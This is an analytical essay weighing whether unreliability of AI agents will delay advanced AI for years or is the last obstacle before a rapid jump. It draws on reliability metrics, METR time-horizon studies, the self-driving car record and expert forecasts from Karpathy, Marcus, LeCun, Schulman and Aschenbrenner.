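# Will unreliability delay advanced AI for years, or is it the last obstacle before a rapid jump?

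## What reliability means and why the same shortfall supports two forecasts

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. By late 2026 the best agents can do many hard tasks some of the time, but there are few tasks they can do nearly every time. Among forecasters who accept this description, some expect unreliability to hold AI back for years, while others think reliability is the last thing missing and expect a rapid jump once developers achieve it.

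Forecasters can disagree in this way even about a single job inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of the company's agents at 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce models. Suppose the rate is 90% a year later. A forecaster who counts percentage points sees a gain of 11 in a year, with 10 to go, and expects near-perfect agents in about eleven months. Another counts failures, which have roughly halved, from 21 in 100 to 10 in 100. If the company can leave the agents alone only when they fail once in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate has to fall another hundredfold, which would take a little over six years at the same pace.

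The 90% figure is invented, but researchers have done both calculations on real measurements. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results reaches 100% in three years. They don't believe that forecast and instead expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, though they concede that they can't know yet.

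However, forecasters who expect a jump have a better argument than straight-line extrapolation. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time evidently has the skills for the job already, but a person still has to check every run because nobody knows in advance which ones will fail. At 99.9%, that person can do something else, so the last few percentage points could free most of the labour at once.

Knowing whether failures share a few causes that developers can fix would help in choosing between the forecasts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted the failed runs of two OpenAI models by type of error. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The comparison is rough because the o1 failures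 came from harder tasks. Still, a forecaster who expects a rapid jump could cite the drop in repeated actions, and one who expects years of delay could cite the rise in giving up early.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does those things: whether it succeeds every time, still succeeds when conditions change slightly, and gives warning when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar division from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and calls the parts consistency, robustness and predictability. It also measures how severe failures are, but leaves severity out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

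Under their measure of consistency, an agent's reliability can be very different from its success rate. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because they wanted a number independent of ability. This is why the definition above covers only tasks that the system is able to do.

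Two simpler quantities come up constantly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%, so the same agent can look almost perfect or very unreliable depending on which number a developer reports. Benefiting from the 99.8% requires a verifier, meaning any way of telling right from wrong results, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person. If the agent instead serves five customers in a row and nobody checks its work, the chance that it gets all five right is 17%.

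Those figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some runs but not others. If it solved those remaining tasks half the time, its average success would be 50%, its pass@5 about 66% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task, independent from run to run, would have the same average but a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

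On those assumptions, two-thirds of GPT-5's failures came from tasks it never solved. By the definitions above, those failures show missing capability, and greater consistency would not fix them. A forecaster cannot determine from a 50% success rate alone how much of the shortfall is unreliability.

Engineers often count success in nines. One nine is 90%, two nines are 99%, three are 99.9%, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. OpenAI's 79% is below one nine. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where the stakes are high need three to five nines before it stops mattering how they fail. Nines measure only how often a system fails, so an agent with one nine that flags its own bad runs may well be more useful than an agent with two nines that fails silently.

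### The time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a given success rate. Kwa and colleagues built it by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, one of the hardest tasks, takes eight hours. For most tasks, the rated length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, but the researchers had to estimate some lengths.

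Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. For each agent the researchers fit a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, or T50. T80 and T99 are the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 80% and 99% of the time. In the original study, T50 doubled about every seven months, and T80 was four to six times shorter than T50. All of these horizons are measured in human time, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people.

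METR reports the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate robustly, as Ord explains in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Useful work may need 99% reliability or far more. But in a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

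Even T50 is imprecise. METR estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. T80 comes from the same fitted curve, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to. METR's latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use far longer and more open-ended tasks than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help estimate T50 for stronger models, but they don't supply the hundreds of clean tasks at each length that T99 requires.

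METR expects T99 to follow much the same trend as T50 and T80. It may be right, but the two forecasters in the opening example disagree mainly about what happens above 90% reliability, where there is the least data.

### Which threshold?

"Advanced AI" is too vague to forecast, so a forecast needs a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability that matters for its effects. People who argue about timelines often have different thresholds in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and complains that only careful forecasters say which they mean.

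Most people picture the threshold as an AI doing a whole occupation. Kwa and colleagues use tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, as a marker, partly because a new employee needs about that long to learn a job's context and start being useful. A long horizon on METR's tasks would not by itself show that an AI could do a whole occupation. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and someone new to the project can do them. An algorithm can also score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can grade.

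Automating AI research is a narrower but perhaps more consequential threshold, because AI that improves AI could speed up whatever comes after it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, stated in September that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. By October its agents were succeeding at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported, from figures for January to July, that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

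Developers also write danger levels into their safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has probably been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development). She drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

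If Cotra is right, AI crossed a danger level in a year when agents at a rival company still failed most research tasks of four to eight hours. An accounting firm could not run on agents that unreliable. Kwa and colleagues likewise decline to rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes month-long tasks only 50% of the time. Unreliability might therefore delay the automation of an occupation for years but do little to stop AI from reaching a danger level sooner, so a forecaster has to consider separately how much it delays each threshold.

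### The two readings as claims about dates

The delay reading holds that reliability problems will keep AI below a threshold for years. A testable version is that no system will automate AI research before the end of 2029, mainly because systems will still fail at work they can already do some of the time. This claim would be false if a system automated AI research in 2028, or if none did so by the end of 2029 but the main cause was a shortage of chips or original ideas.

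According to the last-obstacle reading, AI lacks only reliability, so it will cross the threshold abruptly once developers make it reliable. To be testable, this reading must specify a success rate and a time limit, for example that systems will automate AI research within twelve months of reaching 99% on its component tasks. If people still choose the experiments two years after systems reach 99%, because the agents choose badly, the reading is false. Rabanser and colleagues give some reason to take that possibility seriously by citing a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that lists reliability as only one of six barriers to human-level general AI.

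Both claims could be true. AI might not become reliable until 2032 and then cross the threshold in 2033. But most people who hold the last-obstacle reading also expect reliability to come soon, and that expectation contradicts the delay reading. The dispute is therefore about both how long reliability will take and what will still be missing once it arrives, and evidence on one question may not help answer the other.

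The range of plausible dates is still wide. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow progress. METR observes that changing one poorly known number in a prominent forecasting model, the rate at which growth in time horizons speeds up, can move the forecast for the first AI able to take over coding from 2028 to 2050.

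### Abrupt in what sense?

A test score can jump without a jump in anything else. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a system that could do every task human experts can do, at a given rate of success, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. The measured horizon would have to rise steeply on the way there, even if the underlying improvement were fairly steady.

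An agent's usefulness doesn't rise in step with its success rate. METR notes that some tasks, where errors are costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only above 98% success, so an agent that improves from 97% to 99% on such a task goes from useless to useful. Scores can also rise faster than usefulness. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from real work. METR's newest tests suggest the same for tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even as models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers.

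Effects on employment and output come later still, because firms first have to reorganise work around the tool, which may take years. AI research can speed up sooner, because a developer can use a better agent to work on its next model without finding a customer. The doubling of pace that METR estimates at Anthropic is an example.

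## The case that reliability will hold AI back for years

People who expect years of delay usually compare AI agents to self-driving cars. Engineers built cars that drove well most of the time decades before anyone could safely remove the driver, and these people think AI agents are at a similar stage now.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents good enough to work like an employee would take about ten years. He argued that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". By his rough recollection, his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years and had more to go when he left. At that pace of 20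 to 30 months per nine, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time today would need another three to five years to reach 99.9%.

Karpathy distrusts demonstrations because one misled him. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, now Alphabet's self-driving company, took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. But a car that fails on half its trips will give a perfect ride half the time, so one good drive is almost no evidence of the later nines of reliability.

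Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on more than reliability. He also complained that agents can't remember what people tell them, can't use a computer properly and aren't intelligent enough, and most of those are missing capabilities. When Patel asked why he chose a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

Within two months, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. In November 2025 he did about 80% of his programming by hand, and in December agents did 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". One agent built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes that would have taken a weekend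 three months earlier, according to his account in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

This is a large concession about timing. In October he had said that agents "just don't work" and would need a decade, and for programming that forecast proved wrong almost immediately, so his intuition about timing deserves less weight.

Karpathy's claim about nines holds up much better. He still told anyone whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. An engineer who edits a fifth of the work by hand and watches the rest may be using a tool with one nine or less. Later in 2026 he said that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift" while a small minority saw progress accelerate sharply, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access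 to AI agents*. He also worried that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can review. None of this suggests that the second and third nines came as suddenly as the first.

### Why later nines might cost more

Once engineers have fixed the common failures, they face a long list of situations that are each rare but together happen often. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. A test programme is unlikely to have included that exact sequence, and there are countless others like it.

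The work needed for the next nine of reliability depends on how quickly the situations on this list get rarer. Suppose each one is half as common as the one before. Fixing the most common then halves the failures, fixing the next halves them again, and each nine, a tenfold cut in failures, takes three or four fixes. That matches Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work.

Suppose instead that the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k². After n fixes, the remaining failures are roughly proportional to 1/n, so cutting failures tenfold takes ten times as many fixes in total. If the first 10 fixes made the system 90% reliable, it would take about 100 to reach 99% and 1,000 to reach 99.9%.

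Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, describes something closer to the second case. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of a talk, he says a working demonstration is at most 1% of the work and each further nine of reliability takes about ten times more effort.

The difference between Karpathy's and Dolgov's claims matters a great deal for forecasting because AI developers are increasing their effort. If effort doubles every year and each nine takes the same amount, the nines arrive faster and faster. If each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last, the same growth delivers one about every 3.3 years. The case for a long delay therefore depends on something like Dolgov's version. Karpathy's version, which people quote more often, is consistent with a fairly quick finish if investment keeps growing.

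Rare failures also take a long time to find or rule out. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once per million miles, engineers need about three million miles of driving without a failure. They can test some situations in simulation, but only the ones they think of or can generate.

Working through the list of rare situations may not be enough either. Dolgov thinks the later nines of reliability required design changes, such as fully redundant systems and layers of fallback, and Waymo has rebuilt its driving software around several generations of neural network. This supports the case for delay to the extent that new designs take years. But this is also the argument's weakest point, because one better method can fix thousands of rare situations at once, including some that nobody had listed.

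Patel put a version of this objection to Karpathy, arguing that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down another road. Today's general-purpose models already have much of that ability, so putting AI into a new profession might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of it the models already have, since language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps. He accepted that they generalise more widely than a system built only for driving.

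### The self-driving record

Karpathy noted that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In 1995 a car crossed the United States, driving itself more than 99% of the way, according to an unverified figure in a TubeGraph interview summary. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. About a year and a half later, its cars had met the team's first goal of completing ten chosen routes without a person intervening.

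Self-driving cars have arrived much more slowly than company leaders predicted. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, expected ordinary people to have access to them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Liu (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, reports that Musk later planned for 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but that Tesla had only about 20 running without supervision in June 2026.

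The delay came despite heavy spending. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek put the industry's total spending at about $100 billion. That same month, Ford and Volkswagen gave up on their joint venture, Argo AI. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was about ten years after its cars completed the ten routes, and six years after Karpathy's perfect drive. The service then stayed small for several years.

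After that, Waymo grew quickly. Its first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years, and the next 10 million took one (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million every quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). In September, the service was operating in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

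Waymo had to compete with human drivers who were already very reliable. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets. People therefore drive about 265,000 miles for each such crash, which is more than five nines (99.999%) of reliability per mile. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which adds only about three-quarters of a nine. Its rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone is 95% lower, which adds about 1.3 nines. These are the company's own figures, though it takes the human crash rates from police data.

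Tesla grew later and more abruptly. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). In Texas, the number of Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation rose from 42 in early June to 1,507 on 17 November, when Waymo had 1,321. The November counts come from *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Teslarati, which includes the caveat that a registered car may not be carrying riders. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out that the company didn't make clear whether the total included supervised miles.

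Rare situations still cause trouble at this scale. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to go around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended commercial freeway rides in every market, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). The department cited similar incidents in May, so Waymo had known about this kind of failure for months and had not eliminated it.

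Driverless services also still need some human labour. Karpathy suspects that remote staff help the cars more than passengers realise, although he says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works. The economics are also unsettled. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. In *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, Lyft's chief financial officer told Sriram that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully, and blamed hardware, regulation and public hostility to AI as well as operational problems.

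### How far the comparison holds

Forecasters on either side can cite this history. Waymo took a decade to get from its first successful routes to its first public driverless service, which fits the view that unreliability will delay AI for years. The tenfold rise in paid rides in under two years looks more like the rapid jump we would expect if reliability were the last obstacle, though it came several years after the first service.

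The growth was fast only by Waymo's own standards. At 50 million miles a quarter, its cars cover about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive more than three trillion, so Waymo's share is less than a hundredth of one percent. The share is so small partly because somebody has to build each car and map each city. Software doesn't have that problem, and Karpathy agreed with Patel that AI for office work should spread much faster than anything physical. If agents do become reliable enough, they will probably spread faster than robotaxis have.

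The comparison with driving may also overstate the wait. An office worker can throw away a bad draft and ask for another, but a collision can't be undone. Dolgov himself says driving is harder than digital work because mistakes can kill, decisions have to come within milliseconds, there is no equivalent of the internet to learn from, and the system has to be trustworthy from its first day with the public. An agent that writes memos faces none of these problems to the same degree. Karpathy found coding agents useful as soon as they were good enough to work under supervision, whereas a robotaxi that needs a supervisor in the car saves no labour.

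Karpathy answers that plenty of software resembles driving. A flaw in a live system can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, so he thinks the potential harm is "almost unbounded". Speed makes this worse. Patel imagined an agent that makes a catastrophic mistake only once in seven years' worth of human work. If it works 50 times as fast as a person, it makes one about every seven weeks.

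The self-driving record is therefore a better guide to some tasks than to others, and most occupations include both kinds. A poor first draft of a letter does an accountant little harm, but a wrong figure in a filed tax return can be serious. An AI can't do the whole job without help until it is reliable enough for the tasks that tolerate error least, even if it has been handling the rest for years.

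### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University extend the argument from engineering to institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which gradually transformed the economy. They distinguish between inventing better models, developing products, and spreading those products through society. Models can improve very quickly while the other two stages take decades.

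Unreliability slows both of the later stages. A hospital can learn little from a benchmark score about how a model will behave on its wards, and regulators are right to ask for more, so safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, calls this the capability-reliability gap. Prospect magazine describes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from hospitals, where systems meant to predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use. They also cite the unusual situations that held up self-driving cars, so their case isn't fully independent of Karpathy's. They also helped write the Princeton reliability study, so the study and the essay don't count as two separate expert opinions.

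Their argument is strong for thresholds that depend on adoption, such as automating an occupation. It is much weaker for AI research, where developers are the first to use their own systems and bear most of the losses from failed experiments.

Narayanan seems to have changed his view of recursive self-improvement. In an earlier conversation that O'Reilly published, he said that he and Kapoor didn't expect it to be an exception to the usual patterns of slow adoption. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended their framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still argued that no milestone inside a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. People who expect a jump think such a milestone is possible, and he has allowed that it would at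 least strain his framework, so the disagreement between them is fairly precise.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that capability and reliability differ and that adoption is slow in dangerous settings, but objects to using those points to play down AI's eventual impact. That objection is partly fair. A slow start limits what AI does in the next few years, but we can infer very little from it about how large the effects will eventually be.

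### Unreliability as a property of the method

Some critics think language models are unreliable because of how they work, and that no amount of fixing will be enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on the rest. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he described deep learning, the method behind all current language models, as a pattern-recognition technique that works best when the stakes are low and rough results will do. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary software.

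If Marcus is right, reliability depends on an invention, and nobody can predict when an invention will come by extending a trend. His record is mixed. The capabilities of deep learning rose steeply after he wrote that it was hitting a wall, but the best models still fail in ways their users can't foresee, as he expected. Developers have also moved partway toward his view, since coding agents now run ordinary programs and tests to check their work. That makes his position hard to test, because if such agents became reliable, he could credit the added software.

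Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a mathematical version of the argument in talks from 2023 onward. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, independently of the others, and that nothing ever brings it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

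P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that fixing this flaw would require a major redesign.

The weak assumption is that nothing brings the answer back. Patel told Karpathy that models seem most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake partway through, say so and back up. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability c of recovering at each token. Over a long answer, its chance of being on a correct path settles at

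c / (c + e).

If c is one in 100 and e is still one in 1,000, that chance is 91% whether the answer has 10,000 tokens or a million. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate on hard problems. If most errors were permanent, longer reasoning should have made the models less accurate.

A weaker form of LeCun's claim still holds, because some errors go unnoticed and accumulate. If the chance of such an error is u per token, the chance of success still falls as (1 − u)^n, but more slowly, because u is smaller than e. The wrong assumptions that Karpathy saw agents build on are errors of this type. But the formula doesn't rule out developers reducing u, so it can't show that reliability will take years. That depends on how fast u falls, which can only be found by measuring it.

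### *AI's Reliability Gap*

Arachne Mag's 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* is the fullest recent statement of the view that unreliability will delay advanced AI for years. It asks why anyone should expect dependable AI soon when models are still unreliable after a roughly 10,000-fold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as extra hardware) in four years. Its main evidence is ten recent benchmarks that imitate real work, on which, in the essayist's judgement, no model is close to even one nine, or 90% reliability.

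Those benchmarks measure capability as well as reliability, though. On a test of customer support at a bank, the best model succeeded on about 37% of attempts and had a pass^4 of about 21%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 2%. The same calculation used for GPT-5 on METR's tasks suggests that about 70% of this model's failures were on tasks it can't do at all, so much of the shortfall is missing capability.

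On a benchmark of real tax work, by contrast, the best model succeeded on about 78% of attempts and had a pass^5 of about 29%, which is almost exactly 0.78 to the fifth power. We would expect this result from a model that can do nearly every task but fails more or less at random, which is unreliability in the strict sense. But the match needs some caution, because calculating pass^5 from the average success rate instead of measuring it would give the same figure.

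The point about computing power is weaker than it first appears. People kept giving the models harder work over those four years, and a system from 2022 could hardly have attempted most of these tasks. That may partly explain why the failure rate seems so persistent.

The essayist makes a better argument about training. Recent gains have come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and rewards the successes. This works well in mathematics and coding because a verifier can score each attempt automatically. Most office tasks have no verifier, and users often disagree about what a good result is. Developers can build practice environments for particular jobs, but businesses change, and an environment may be out of date before the training has paid for itself. A capable person can learn a new task in days, while retraining a model may take months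 and millions of dollars.

If that is right, reliability will come first in work that a program can check and much later in other work. Karpathy's sudden change of mind fits this pattern, since it concerned programming. The essayist's finding that AI has progressed more slowly on tests of customer support and factual accuracy than on a broad index of ability also fits. That comparison is loose, because ten points may be harder to gain on one test than on another, and the essayist admits that no one can yet forecast reliability with much confidence.

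A reader commenting on the essay replied that people are unreliable too, and that software companies cope by having other people test and review the work. Different models could take those roles and go through the cycle much faster, so the whole process might be as dependable as a human team even if no single model were. The reader suspected that running so many models still cost too much, since letting developers automate their whole workflow could easily double what a company pays per developer.

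## The case that reliability is the last obstacle before a rapid jump

People who expect a rapid jump accept most of this record. They agree that agents fail too often, but they think today's agents lack little else they would need to do a whole job.

### Three forecasts from 2024

In early 2024, AI agents were mostly demonstrations. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, attributed this to a lack of "nines of reliability". Models couldn't chain steps together with a high enough probability of success to produce anything that looked like an agent. He thought this mattered more than their inability to stay with a task for hours or weeks, which Patel had suggested as the cause. Douglas therefore thought agents might arrive as a step function, with a flat stretch and then a jump. The next, larger model might be reliable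 enough even if its general ability rose only a little.

Patel objected that long tasks are hard because small failure rates compound over many steps. Douglas agreed, and said the problem would go away if models solved each basic task 99% of the time instead of 90%. That is true only for tasks with fairly few steps.

Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher on the same episode, added that some of the suddenness comes from how people measure success. He cited research led by Rylan Schaeffer on tests that give credit only for a completely correct answer. A model's success rate on such a test might climb from one in 1,000 to one in 100 to one in ten. Developers can track that progress, but customers see only a product that doesn't work and then one that does, so on this account agents would surprise customers much more than developers.

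Coding agents did take off, and Karpathy's sudden change of habits in December 2025 looks a lot like the step Douglas described. But Douglas had already dropped his explanation by May 2025, when he told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that nines of reliability were probably not what had been limiting agents. He now thought agents lacked context and struggled with loosely defined problems and changes across many files, though they did well wherever a developer could give them good feedback. Bricken, by then his colleague at Anthropic, still thought the main problem was reliability.

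Douglas also predicted that within a year agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent work on their own. That was about right for programming if a 50% success rate counts, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at that rate was nearly five hours. He was more cautious about tax returns, which he didn't expect a model to prepare with "a high degree of trust" by May 2026. The 78% success rate on the tax benchmark described earlier suggests he was right.

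In May 2024, models could work coherently for about five minutes. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*, Patel asked Schulman whether we should expect human-level AI as soon as training on long projects let models stay coherent for much longer.

Schulman saw some reason to expect a jump, because people seem to use the same mental processes to plan for next month and for ten years from now. A model that learned to plan might therefore suddenly cope with much longer tasks. However, he also expected "other miscellaneous deficits", such as poor taste or trouble with ambiguity, and mundane barriers, such as software that a model couldn't operate. He couldn't say which of these would matter most. He still agreed that it was reasonable to plan for human-level AI arriving very soon.

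His forecast has held up well. He expected models to carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, and they do. The deficits he guessed at are also close to the ones people report now. For example, METR's staff found the AI-designed evaluations useless. We could call the problem unreliability if one design in five had been good, but none were useful, so it looks more like a missing capability.

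Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, made the most ambitious forecast in June 2024. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his series Situational Awareness, calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He thought models had a great deal of ability they couldn't use, and he called removing their handicaps "unhobbling". His best evidence was a set of METR tests. The underlying GPT-4 model succeeded on 5% of tasks, the released version with extra training on 20%, and a version with later training, better tools and better supporting software on nearly 40%.

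Aschenbrenner wanted to remove three handicaps. Models knew nothing about the company they were working for, couldn't use a computer as people do, and could think for only a few hundred tokens, or about a few minutes of human thought. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to notice errors and keep going for millions of tokens, equivalent to months of human work. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire like anyone else.

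He expected the economic value of AI to jump when this worker arrived, with something like a "sonic boom". Weaker models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a company's systems, while a drop-in worker would take hardly any, so many companies might still be fitting in the weaker models when it arrived.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) replied that being "mostly reliable" isn't enough, because a research agent that occasionally makes something up and then builds on it will soon produce useless work. He doubted that unhobbling would help, since better tools don't make a model better at judging which information to trust. He argued that models couldn't reason, citing the ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

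Aschenbrenner was right about longer thinking, since models that reason at length appeared within months. Models can also now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them. But Karpathy's complaint that agents build on wrong assumptions is very close to what Kannegieter predicted. The drop-in worker also hasn't arrived. OpenAI's own agents fail most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a remote worker would need to handle work that takes weeks. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, and he warned that his error bars were large and that we might get stuck with expert chatbots.

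Of the three, only Douglas claimed that reliability in the strict sense was what agents lacked, and he took it back. The handicaps Aschenbrenner described were mostly missing capabilities, and Schulman expected several things to be missing.

### The missing gear

In debates about AI timelines, the "missing gear" argument compares AI to a clock that lacks one gear. The clock can't keep time at all until that gear is added, and then it works fully. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes the idea as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

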